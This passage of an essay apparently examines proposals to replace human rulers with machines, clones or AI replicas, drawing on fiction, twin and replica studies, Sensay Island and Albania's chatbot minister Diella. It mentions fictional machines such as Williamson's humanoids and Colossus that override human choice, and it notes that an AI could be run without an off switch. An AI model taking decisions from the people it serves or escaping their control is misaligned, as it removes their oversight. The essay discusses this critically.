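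### What a story can prove

An author can make a fictional machine reliable simply by saying that it is. Asimov gives his robots laws they can't break, and Banks gives most of his Minds a kind disposition. A story can be used to explore what might follow from such a premise, but it can't show that the premise is true. If engineers could build "do not harm a human being" into a robot's brain, a robot mayor might well be as incorruptible as Calvin claims in "Evidence", but whether they can is an engineering question that the story can't settle.

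Stories are more useful as counterexamples to claims about what must happen. Williamson describes machines whose only purpose is to protect people but which aren't good for them. If the case makes sense, it refutes the claim that such machines are bound to be good for people, even though humanoids don't exist. The Culture is a similar counterexample to the claim that life under machines is bound to be miserable, but neither example shows which outcome is more likely.

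Readers still have to check whether the events follow from the premise or only suit the plot, and one way is to change a detail. If the President in *Colossus* had kept a working off switch, most of the novel could not have happened, so its disaster depends on that one decision. Underhill would have been nearly as badly off if the humanoids had allowed him his hammer but forbidden something else, because the problem is that they make the final decision about which risks he may take.

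The frequency of disasters in fiction about machine rulers is poor evidence of how real ones would turn out. Writers need conflict, and few people would buy a novel about a computer that governed for decades without problems. Even Banks sets many of his plots among spies and wars at the edges of the Culture, because life inside it is too comfortable to provide much conflict.

Evidence about false alarms has to come from real incidents. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the American military's warning screens as if it were a Soviet attack. In September 1983, a few months after *WarGames* opened, Soviet satellites indicated that a handful of American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction. One such case shows that the situation in the film can occur, but it can't show that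 human doubt is usually right.

President Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's computers like that. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The film prompted a good question, but answering it required examining the actual computers.

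## Cloned rulers and digital copies of people

Another version of the substitution argument keeps a human, or a copy of one, in charge. Its premise is that a few people have governed well, but when they die, birth or an election may pick a fool to succeed them. The proposed solution is to find one reliable ruler and copy her, either as a clone or as a digital replica, a program that answers as she would.

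A supporter of copying a particular person as a ruler has to show only that this person judged well and that their good judgement will survive the copying. She doesn't need to show that a machine could judge better than people in general.

### Clones in power

In the television series *Foundation* (2021 onwards), a galactic emperor called Cleon has himself cloned so that the Empire will never change hands. When the story begins, his clones have ruled for about four centuries. Three are alive at any time: a youth called Brother Dawn, the ruling Brother Day, and an elderly adviser called Brother Dusk. The series takes its setting from Asimov's novels, but its writers invented the clones. Each clone grows up in the same palace beside two older versions of himself, so the arrangement copies much of Cleon's life as well as his DNA.

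The clones diverge anyway. In the first season the youngest, Cleon XIV, hides his colour-blindness because the court treats any difference as a defect. Rebels had tampered with the stored DNA, and the ruling emperor isn't an exact copy either. In the second season a later emperor plans to marry and have children, which would end the cloning. His main obstacle is Demerzel, a robot whom the first Cleon bound to protect the dynasty and who has raised every clone since. The first Cleon had tried to keep power for himself for ever, but much of it passed to Demerzel.

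In Arthur C. Clarke's gentler novel *Imperial Earth* (1975), the engineer Malcolm Makenzie has made Saturn's moon Titan prosperous and governs it. Damage to his genes means he can't have healthy children, so he has himself cloned to keep the family in charge. His clone Colin inherits the damage and does the same. In 2276 Colin's clone Duncan, who also has the damage, travels to Earth to celebrate five centuries of American independence and to bring home a clone of himself. He returns instead with a clone of Karl Helmer, a dead friend from a rival family, and his friendship with Karl thus ends the Makenzie succession after two clones.

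C. J. Cherryh's *Cyteen* (1988) gives the most serious treatment of copying a person. Ariane Emory, a brilliant scientist and politician, runs a laboratory that designs people's minds. After she dies, her colleagues clone her to get her abilities back. An earlier attempt to clone a famous physicist had failed, so this time they try to recreate Emory's childhood as well as her genes. A colleague acts as the girl's mother, and the laboratory sends that colleague away when the girl is about seven, the age at which Emory lost her own mother.

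The second Ariane does become brilliant and powerful. But she learns that she is a copy and reads the advice the first Ariane left for her, which no one had been able to give the first. She also befriends Justin Warrick, whom the original had sexually abused when he was young. Better laboratory records of the first life let the second girl learn more from it, which makes her own life less like it.

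### How alike identical twins are

Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, so the best evidence about human clones comes from identical twins, who share nuclear DNA as clones do. The first cloned cat, born in Texas in 2001, had a different coat from the original.

Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied identical twins raised in different families. In 1990 they reported that these twins' scores on a personality questionnaire had an average correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.49 for identical twins raised together. A correlation of 1 would mean that one twin's score exactly predicts the other's, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it is no help in predicting it.

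We can turn this into a typical difference between two people. If their scores have a correlation of r and each varies across the population with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

σ√(2(1 − r))

For two strangers r is 0, so the gap is about 1.41σ. For identical twins r is 0.5, so the gap is σ, about 70% as large. Some of the twins' gap is measurement error, since people don't answer a questionnaire the same way twice, but even a generous correction leaves twins noticeably different.

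The figures count against the laboratory's plan in *Cyteen* to recreate a person by restaging her upbringing. Twins who grow up together share parents, a house and a decade, a closer match than any team could stage a lifetime later. Yet their personalities are no more alike than those of separated twins. Their differences seem to come mostly from small or accidental things, such as a friendship or an illness, which nobody records, so a clone's guardians would not know to reproduce them.

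A clone of an exceptional person is also likely to be less exceptional than the original. Suppose the original was two standard deviations above average in patience, roughly the top 2%. With a correlation of 0.5, we should expect her clone to be only one standard deviation above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one clone in eight would be as patient as she was. If good government also takes courage, and courage is unrelated to patience, about one in 65 would match her in both.

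One in eight is much better than picking somebody at random, which would succeed about once in 44 tries. It is also better than ordinary inheritance. Parents' and children's scores on such questionnaires correlate at only about 0.15, so about one child in 23 would be as patient as the parent. A clone would be more likely to match the original in intelligence than in temperament, because identical twins' intelligence scores are more alike, with correlations of about 0.7 or higher even when the twins grow up apart. But the pride and passion that worried Plato and Aristotle are matters of temperament.

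A questionnaire also can't measure how anyone behaves in office. The nearest thing to a test is Poland, where the identical twins Lech and Jarosław Kaczyński were president and prime minister at the same time in 2006 and 2007. They had founded a party together and agreed about most things, though many Poles thought Lech was more conciliatory. After Lech died in a plane crash in 2010, Jarosław ran for president and lost. One pair of brothers proves very little, but voters evidently didn't judge Jarosław by his twin's record alone.

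### Objections to cloning for office

Thomas Paine complained in 1776 that hereditary succession often gives mankind "an ass for a lion". Cloning partly answers him, since a clone of an able ruler is more likely to be able than an ordinary heir. Its supporters can also claim the main practical advantage of monarchy, that everyone knows who comes next. But a clone takes twenty years to grow up, so a country needs regents or several clones of different ages, as in *Foundation*. Two clones of the same age would also have equally good claims to the throne.

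One objection is that the copy keeps the original's faults, as with the Makenzies' damaged genes. A supporter can reply that every ruler has faults, and that these are at least familiar. If the original was careless with money, the constitution can give the budget to someone else. This is an advantage over an unknown heir. However, people at court would know the faults too, and a courtier who worked out how to flatter one clone could teach his children to flatter the next. The reply also depends on the clone closely resembling the original. If the resemblance is only moderate, the clone may lack the known faults and have new ones instead, and the same goes for the virtues.

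Copies also share blind spots, so averaging their judgements removes less noise than averaging those of unrelated people. For a council of n people whose errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the squared noise by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Suppose three clones' errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess based on twins' personalities. Averaging their judgments would then reduce squared noise to two-thirds of a single clone's, compared with one-third for unrelated people, and even a thousand clones could not reduce it below half. Shared errors also persist across generations. A new ruler from another family or party often questions an old policy, but a clone may find it as natural as the last one did. Outside advisers would help if they had some power over decisions. A legislature of unrelated people that could overrule the clone would help more, but the clone would then be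 one influence on government among several, which would weaken the case for copying her.

A ruler who suits one period may not suit the next. British voters dismissed Winston Churchill in July 1945, two months after he had led them to victory in Europe, largely because they wanted houses and healthcare. Keeping cells from several good rulers and cloning whichever one the times require would bring back the human judgement that cloning was meant to avoid. Somebody would have to forecast what the country will need in twenty years and then choose a candidate, by election or appointment, while knowing less about the candidates than voters do now. The clone would probably learn from her own times, but then her suitability would come from her upbringing rather than from the DNA she was chosen for.

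Hereditary monarchs have this problem too, though in one respect less severely. Each marriage brings in new genes and relatives, so a line of dull rulers may improve by luck.

The last objection is moral. Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and a state that creates a child to fill an office seems clearly to break this rule. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off the main choices of a child's life before she is old enough to make them.

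One reply is that the clone has no complaint, because without the plan she would never have existed. That may excuse making her, but it doesn't excuse how people treat her afterwards. A better reply is that people already have children partly to fill a role. Kings have wanted heirs, and farmers have wanted someone to take over the farm. Few people think these children were wronged by being born, provided their parents also loved them for their own sake. The state could treat a clone as well as a good royal family treats a prince, and let her refuse the crown, just as Edward VIII was able to abdicate in 1936.

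I think this reply succeeds against the claim that cloning for office is always wrong. But if the clone has a right to refuse, the country may not get the ruler it planned for. The argument also depends on the clone being a faithful copy, and a girl who grows up freely may turn out quite unlike the original, so her guardians have a reason to control her. In *Cyteen*, the guardians take away the woman the girl believes is her mother because their timetable requires it, which is consistent with their aim.

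### Software that answers for a particular person

Making a digital replica doesn't require creating a child, and the replica can start work at once. Its makers can also try to copy what a person learned and decided, not only her genes. Researchers have tested the accuracy of such replicas by asking them and the people they copy the same questions.

The best-known attempt to make digital copies of people is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer a standard survey as that person would. The participants also answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

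The headline figure in the first version of the work, in 2024, was 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means replicas matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, not that the replicas gave the right answer 85% of the time.

The researchers have since revised the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are the shares of survey answers that each method got right:

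| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Replica with only age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Replica with the interview | 69.4% |
| Replica with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the 2024 measure, the best of these replicas would score about 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5). But always giving the most common answer, regardless of the individual, would score about 75%. It is more informative to say that the replica closes about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency, which is a real achievement. A replica that knew only basic demographic facts did hardly better than the most common answer.

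The replicas did much worse at predicting how participants would play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. No replica predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice, and adding the interview didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without capturing how they act on them when incentives change. This is a serious gap for a copied ruler, because an interview mostly records how she would like to think she would act, and we need to know what she would do when an ally offers her a favour.

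*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. The researchers built a replica of each of 2,058 Americans from their answers to about 500 questions on personality, abilities and preferences. The answers came from a public dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers then invited the people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and gave the replicas the same tasks.

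Accuracy was one minus the distance between the replica's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The replicas averaged 0.748. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Replicas built from only fourteen demographic facts scored 0.746, so hundreds of further answers about each person raised accuracy by only 0.002.

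The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their replicas', which reflects whether the replicas put people in the right order. If one person rates her lack of control over her life at 2 and another rates his at 4, replica answers of 3 and 5 are no more accurate than two answers of 3, but they get the order right. The correlation averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 using demographic facts alone. It was lower for political questions and for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than another, and a politician's job involves many of both.

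Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, an older model, but the researchers found no improvement with several others, including Gemini 3 Pro. Park and colleagues did find an improvement. When they repeated some of the same checks, their best replicas agreed with the real person more often than with a generic answer (73% against 64%). The newer model and the interviews may both be part of the reason. Their test was also easier in one way, because the survey covers attitudes that the interviews discuss. They removed questions that overlapped too much, but estimate that the interviews still state the answer to about one question in ten. On personality, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that most models stay close to guesses about people in general, and that a low average error can hide this.

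A replica of a dead ruler would be harder to test than the replicas in these studies, which researchers could check against answers from the living originals. The makers of a Marcus Aurelius replica could compare its answers with decisions he is known to have made, but the model's training data probably already includes accounts of those decisions. They would have nothing to check its answers against on modern questions such as carbon taxes.

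A replica may also differ from its original in ways that look like improvements. Peng and colleagues found that replicas often knew more than their originals and reasoned more strictly. A minister might welcome these differences, but they remove the reason for copying a particular person. People trusted the original because of her record, and the replica makes decisions differently from the way she did.

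### Sensay Island

Sensay, a London startup that makes AI replicas of people, says it has already set up a government of replicas. *Sensay Island is world's first AI-governed nation* (Palamountain, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the company would launch an AI-governed island in the Philippines, with a government made up of replicas of 17 historical figures. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) lists them, with Marcus Aurelius as president, Churchill as prime minister, Nelson Mandela at justice, Florence Nightingale at health and Sun Tzu at defence. None of them came from the Philippines, and the founder, Dan Thomson, said he had never thought about that.

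The company says people anywhere can apply to become "e-residents" and submit proposals. The replicas debate each proposal, comment on one another's arguments and vote, and people carry out the decision. An AI system drafted the charter. According to VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?*, the charter provides for a Human Override Assembly of nine elected residents. Thomson says the island will show what government looks like without lobbyists or personal gain. The island's website, quoted by NDTV, calls it a "sovereign micronation".

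Much less has happened on the island itself. In 2025 Thomson told Tech.eu that it was "basically one hut and a caretaker named Mike". A year later, McBride reported in *He declared a new country governed by AI*, for CNN Travel, that Mike was still the only resident. No state recognises the island as a country. Early reports said that Sensay had bought it, but Thomson told CNN that he had a lease and development rights. He did not respond to a request to confirm the documents, and the provincial government did not answer CNN's questions.

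Thomson says that about 12,000 people have registered an interest in becoming residents, which is free and non-binding. In 2025 the plan was to admit observers from the middle of 2026, with residents to follow. By mid-2026 he was hoping to begin the experiment with e-residents that summer and open the residency programme in 2027. The chatbots exist, and reporters have talked to the one called Churchill. So far they have governed at most one person, a gardener, so the island provides no evidence about whether replicas govern well or badly.

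The Sensay project is more useful as an example of what people do when they try to copy a ruler. Thomson said that the replicas would share their originals' approach to large decisions but not their quirks and grudges. Churchill despised Gandhi, but his replica's response to CNN was that the two "are united by principles larger than our historical disagreements", which sounds more like a press statement than like Churchill. The replica is in effect a new character with Churchill's name, because someone at Sensay had to decide which of his traits were judgement and which were foibles, and some, such as his stubbornness, were arguably both.

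The plan also brings back the choice of successor that copying was supposed to remove. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that a project with one company and one founder behind it is "deeply anti-democratic". Thomson answered that residents could nominate a replacement for any cabinet member and put it to a vote, and that he would not step in even if they ended up with Stalin, Mussolini, Hitler and Genghis Khan. This addresses part of Nelson's complaint, though Sensay would still build whichever replica won. If residents can vote Marcus Aurelius out, the country again depends on its voters' judgement, and they would be choosing among characters that a company has edited.

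### Copying the governed

In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed copying citizens instead of rulers, by giving everyone a personal software agent trained on that person's answers and data. As Lechterman describes the idea, the agents would negotiate legislation with one another and approve it, so the country would need fewer politicians or none. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) develops a similar model in which each citizen's agent would read every bill and vote as its owner would want. The owner could decide how much freedom to give the agent and could take over on any question she cared about.

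This is appealing because it would make direct democracy practical. Citizens can't read every bill, so they now choose a representative every few years and have to accept all of that person's opinions. An agent could side with one party on taxes and another on prisons.

This proposal differs greatly from a cabinet of dead statesmen, because nobody claims that the agents judge better than people do. A faithful agent would remove the politician's self-interest and the citizen's lack of time, but it would reproduce its owner's other failings, such as ignorance and prejudice. Lavi says the agents are not meant to be political clones and compares them to lawyers, who act for us and know more about the subject than we do. But an agent that uses its own expertise may vote differently from its uninformed owner, and someone has to decide when it should.

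The agents wouldn't have to be perfect copies for the system to work. Suppose 48% of citizens favour a law. If 15% of the agents on each side vote the wrong way, the law gets 48.6% of the votes and still fails, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. But if only the opponents' agents make mistakes, and 10% of them vote for the law, it gets 53.2% and passes against the wishes of the majority. The direction of the errors therefore matters more than their number, and Peng and colleagues found one-sided errors. Their replicas were more willing than the real people to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. They were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, whose wishes would then count for less. In the newer test by Park and colleagues, the gaps in accuracy by income and education were no larger than the gaps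 in how consistently people in those groups answered, and the replicas had almost no partisan lean, so better agents may largely solve this problem.

Lavi assumes that engineers will eventually fix such errors and asks what problems would remain. One worry is populism, because people can be careless with opinions that have no consequences for them, and propaganda could mislead millions of agents at once. She proposes separate, stricter procedures for the most basic laws, like the procedures that protect a constitution. This would limit the damage, but ordinary laws can also do a lot of harm.

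Another objection is privacy, because the agents would hold a record of everyone's political views. Lavi replies that banks and armies manage to keep secrets online, that people now care less about political anonymity, and that they may not need it once power is spread among all citizens. I find this unconvincing, because the secret ballot also protects people from employers, landlords and husbands, who would still have power over them.

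Lavi worries most about who would set the system up. Only a government could do it, and it would have to give away its power afterwards. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that politics is heading for disaster, so even a slight chance that leaders would adopt the system makes it worth developing. But anyone making that wager must also consider the bad outcomes. A government that wanted to keep its power might build the agents, announce that everyone now had a vote on everything, and secretly change how the agents voted.

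Lechterman's objections would remain even if the agents were honest and accurate. Writing good laws takes skills that most citizens don't have, and people with more education and free time would train their agents better. People also change their minds when they have to defend their views to somebody who disagrees, and an agent that votes on the answers its owner gave last year skips that debate. Lavi would let owners step in whenever they liked, which protects those who do, but checking an agent takes time. If a parliament votes on 300 bills a year, an owner who spends ten minutes on each will need fifty hours.

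## Machines in public office and public support for them

Sensay's replicas govern at most one person, but in September 2025 Albania, a country of about 2.3 million people, appeared to try the same thing in earnest. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot named Diella the title of minister and said it would clean up public procurement, the process by which a state buys goods and services such as roads and medicines. Diella was supposed to remove corruption, a failing that the studies of judges and forecasters didn't measure. It is therefore a useful test of the fourth step of the substitution argument, the claim that the substitute does not bring the human failing back.

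### A country of cousins

When Rama presented his new cabinet, bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement. A week later, parliament approved the government in a session that included a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress. According to the script, quoted in El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report from the news agency EFE, Diella had no personal ambitions or interests, and its decisions would be free of prejudice, favouritism, nepotism and corruption. It also had no relatives to favour, no friends to give contracts to and no emotions to cloud its judgement, according to a passage quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*.

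Rama made the same case. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffees and isn't afraid of reprisals.

This argument is better than the costume and the screens might suggest. A program that ranks bids has no family and can't be frightened, so it avoids two pressures that human officials face. Even an honest official in a small town will face reproach from relatives if she turns down her cousin's bid, and if the bidder has violent friends, she may be in danger. Higher pay won't protect her from either pressure, and training won't help much.

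But Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. He said it would process data and give quick answers, which it did better than people. In the same statement he promised that public tenders would be "100%" free of corruption. It is hard to see how they could be if an official still makes the final decision, because her cousin can still try to influence her. Advice from a machine would make corruption harder only if she couldn't easily ignore it, for example if the law required her to publish the machine's ranking and explain in writing why she departed from it.

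### From help desk to cabinet

Diella began as a chatbot that helped people find services and obtain documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and launched it in January 2025. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. These figures suggest that people found it useful, but they aren't evidence of how well it would handle procurement, which requires choosing between companies that want the same contract.

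The promotion changed little about the software's position. Diella received no building, staff or budget of its own, and AKSHI went on running it. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had given no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it. Diella's face is that of the actor Anila Bisha, who had agreed to let the state use her likeness for the assistant on e-Albania but says she never agreed to play a minister. She is suing for €1 million and says strangers now call her Diella in the street. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), a court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar immediately but allowed her case to go ahead.

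### The investigation of AKSHI

Within months, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy placed under house arrest. They suspect people at the agency of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. A technology businessman was also allegedly kidnapped and threatened to make him withdraw from a tender. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Karçanaj has since left her post and, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*, reports to the prosecutors under a court order. No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

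EFE found no indication that anyone had used Diella's platform for wrongdoing. The suspicions concern the agency's ordinary purchasing, so they don't show that Diella was corrupt.

The investigation still counts against the fourth step. The people who built and ran Diella could change it, and they presumably have relatives to favor, even though Diella has none. If the accusations are right, the government had entrusted its remedy for rigged tenders to an agency that was rigging them. Norbert Wiener had a similar fear that governing machines would serve whoever controlled them.

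Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's members of parliament, draws a stronger conclusion, telling El País that no algorithm can solve the problem in a corrupt government. That goes too far, because corrupt people sometimes build things that work. Outsiders should still check whether the builders have kept a way to tamper with the system. In Diella's case, independent engineers would need access to the code and to a record of every change, without the government being able to refuse.

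The same prosecutors have also accused an official more senior than AKSHI's managers, Rama's deputy Belinda Balluku, of treating bidders unequally in public tenders. They asked for her suspension about two months after Diella's appointment to the cabinet. The Constitutional Court barred her from her duties in February 2026, a ruling that Rama criticised. Whatever the outcome of her case, a program that checks bids for a ministry does little to restrain a minister who can decide what the ministry buys.

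### Who answers for Diella?

The opposition had asked from the start whom the police would arrest if Diella, the new minister, made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Sali Berisha, a former prime minister who leads the Democratic Party and has faced accusations of corruption, asked who would control Diella. Channels TV quotes his promise to go to the Constitutional Court.

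Thirty-nine of the party's members of parliament did so, challenging parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025 that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given Rama duties with no basis in the constitution or the law.

The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and announced its reasons on 9 November. *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja*, an Albanian press account of the judgment, reports that most of the reasons were procedural. The decrees were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and did not lay down general rules, so the court could not review them as legislation. The members of parliament also lacked standing to bring a dispute over the powers of institutions, because they had not identified any power of their own that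 the decrees infringed. The court therefore did not rule on the merits.

Even so, the judges described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and can't act independently, and they said nothing in the decrees makes it a member of the cabinet. In their view, technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and responsibility for anything officials do through an AI system stays with the official or body to whom the law gives the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* reports that the court also requires institutions to keep AI systems under human supervision and be able to suspend them if somebody may have tampered with the data.

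Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have decided the case on its merits because a minister has to be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility. They also argued that calling Diella a minister conflicts with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was not only a matter of image.

The majority's answer to the opposition's question is that, in principle, an official who unlawfully awards a contract on Diella's advice is responsible for the award. But the court could say this only because, in its view, no substitution had taken place. The losing bidder could sue the official, but if she can't check the rankings she signs, she may be little more than a scapegoat.

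Rama now describes Diella in much the same way as the court. In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account. This position is sensible and consistent with his original remark about final decisions. But it gives up most of what made the speech in parliament attractive, because the officials in a human institution in Albania will have relatives they could favour.

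### A year later

That same month, EFE summarised an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear almost a year after the appointment. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development. The officials in charge had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

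In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing, which he said the government was ready to start building, in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Each company would have a virtual file drawing on more than forty public registers, so it would no longer have to collect paperwork before bidding. Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, and was "being prepared" to help with all three. The agency's summary adds that people will still make the decisions.

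In a video that accompanied the presentation, the avatar said that Diella's latest version was handling about 20,000 conversations a day on e-Albania, according to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. People write Diella's speeches to suit the occasion. In this one, Diella said it felt honoured that the prime minister had asked it to attend, although a year earlier its lack of emotions had been presented as its great advantage.

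It is not yet clear from Diella whether software can reduce corruption in Albanian procurement. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País in early 2026 that it was too early to judge, and that people should judge Diella by its narrower task of spotting irregularities and checking whether companies qualify to bid. That standard is fair, but applying it requires results from tenders, and the system that would produce them is only now being built.

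Rama's speech also contains some evidence for a different remedy, ordinary changes to law and administration. He said that 31% of procurement procedures involved direct negotiation without prior notice in 2012, before he took office, and that this had fallen to 2.4% by last year. If the figures are right, those changes achieved the reduction without Diella. But the figures don't show that the remaining tenders were honest, because a tender with a public notice and four bidders counts as competitive even if an official has already chosen the winner.

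### Where people still decide

Even if the new system works as planned and nobody tampers with the code, it will still depend on people at several points, and a dishonest official could exploit any of those points.

Take a tender for a road. Firm A asks for €9 million and has 10 years' experience, and firm B asks for €10 million and has 15 years'. The program gives points for price in proportion to the lowest bid, and points for experience in proportion to the longest record. An official decides how much each should count:

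| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price 80 points, experience 20 | 80 + 13.3 = **93.3** | 72 + 20 = **92** |
| Price 60 points, experience 40 | 60 + 26.7 = 86.7 | 54 + 40 = **94** |

Firm A wins under the first set of weights and firm B under the second. Both sets look reasonable, and the program makes no mistake in either case. An official who can guess which firms will bid can therefore pick the winner by choosing the weights before the program receives any offers. More crudely, she could set a requirement that only her cousin meets, such as having built three mountain tunnels.

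People could also manipulate the data the program receives. A clerk at the tax office could delete a company's debts from the register, and the program would then report that the company had none. Or somebody could threaten firm A until it withdrew, as prosecutors allege happened to the businessman in the AKSHI case. The program would then receive only firm B's bid and might find nothing wrong with it.

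Then somebody has to act on the result. Firm A might win with its bid of €9 million and ask for another €2 million once the work has started. If a friendly official agrees, the road costs more than firm B would have charged, but software that stops at the award of the contract would still record a saving of €1 million.

A defender of Diella can answer several of these points. If the program drafts the specifications from a standard template, an official who wants to insert the three tunnels has to change the text, which leaves a record. If it compares each contract's final cost with the original bid, friendly officials become easier to spot. Software can also search thousands of tenders for patterns, such as two companies that take turns to win, which no human inspector has time to do. These would be improvements, but the software doesn't need to be a minister to make them.

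Machines in public office move the opportunity for corruption. Someone who wants to rig a hundred tenders now may have to bribe officials in a hundred offices. With a central system, bribing the person who controls the template might be enough. That could be an improvement, because a few people are easier to watch closely than thousands, but it could be much worse if nobody outside the government is allowed to watch them. Separating the checker from the buyer helps. Federal auditors in Brazil have for years used a program called Alice to scan tender notices for signs of irregularities. The auditors don't run the tenders they check, and they look into the program's warnings themselves. In Albania, by contrast, AKSHI built and ran Diella while also buying technology for the state.

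### Candidates made of software

Before Diella was appointed to the cabinet, several people had tried to win elections for software or for a person who promised to follow it.

| Candidate | Year and place | Who controlled the software | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa | 2018, Russia (president) | Yandex, the company whose voice assistant it was | None; never on the ballot |
| SAM | From 2017, New Zealand (parliament) | Nick Gerritsen, an entrepreneur, and his team | None; never on the ballot |
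| Michihito Matsuda | 2018, Tama, Tokyo (mayor) | Matsuda, a human candidate, and his backers | 4,013 |
| VIC | 2024, Cheyenne, Wyoming (mayor) | Victor Miller, using OpenAI's technology | 327 |
| AI Steve | 2024, Brighton Pavilion, UK (parliament) | Steve Endacott and Neural Voice, the company he chaired | 179 |

The candidates proposed different roles for AI. Matsuda put a robot on his posters and promised to use AI to make the city's administration fairer, but he would legally have been an ordinary mayor. Miller promised to let VIC make every decision while he carried out the tasks that required a body. Endacott's AI Steve talked to constituents and collected their ideas, and Endacott would have voted accordingly in Westminster.

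VIC's campaign is the clearest example of a company's control over such a candidate. In June 2024 OpenAI shut down a version of VIC because its rules prohibited using its tools for political campaigning. If Miller had already been mayor, the San Francisco company could have removed Cheyenne's decision-maker by closing an account, and the city's voters would have had no say. Miller might then have had to govern by his own judgement.

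The three candidates who reached a ballot each won less than a tenth of the vote. These results may be weak evidence of what voters think of machines in office, since independent candidates with odd ideas usually lose, and a voter could like the idea of an AI politician without wanting Miller's. Researchers have to ask people directly to find out what they think of the idea itself.

### What people say they want

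In the best-known survey, conducted in 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they would favour cutting the number of members in their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support was highest in Spain (66%), followed by Italy (59%) and Estonia (56%). Majorities opposed the idea in Britain (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported it, and 60% of Americans opposed it.

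Newspaper reports that half of Europeans wanted to replace politicians with algorithms made a stronger claim than the survey supports. If the researchers divided their sample evenly among the countries, they questioned about 250 people in each, which gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The German and Estonian results could then easily come from evenly split populations.

The question is a more serious problem, because it asks about both cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to an AI. Somebody who thinks parliament has too many members might say yes without caring who or what gets the empty seats. Many Italians wanted a smaller parliament even without AI. In September 2020, some months before IE published its results, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600. A smaller percentage of Italians told IE they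 wanted fewer politicians and an AI.

IE had asked a simpler question in 2019, whether an AI should make important decisions about running the country, and only about a quarter of Europeans were in favour. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the change in wording probably explains much of the difference.

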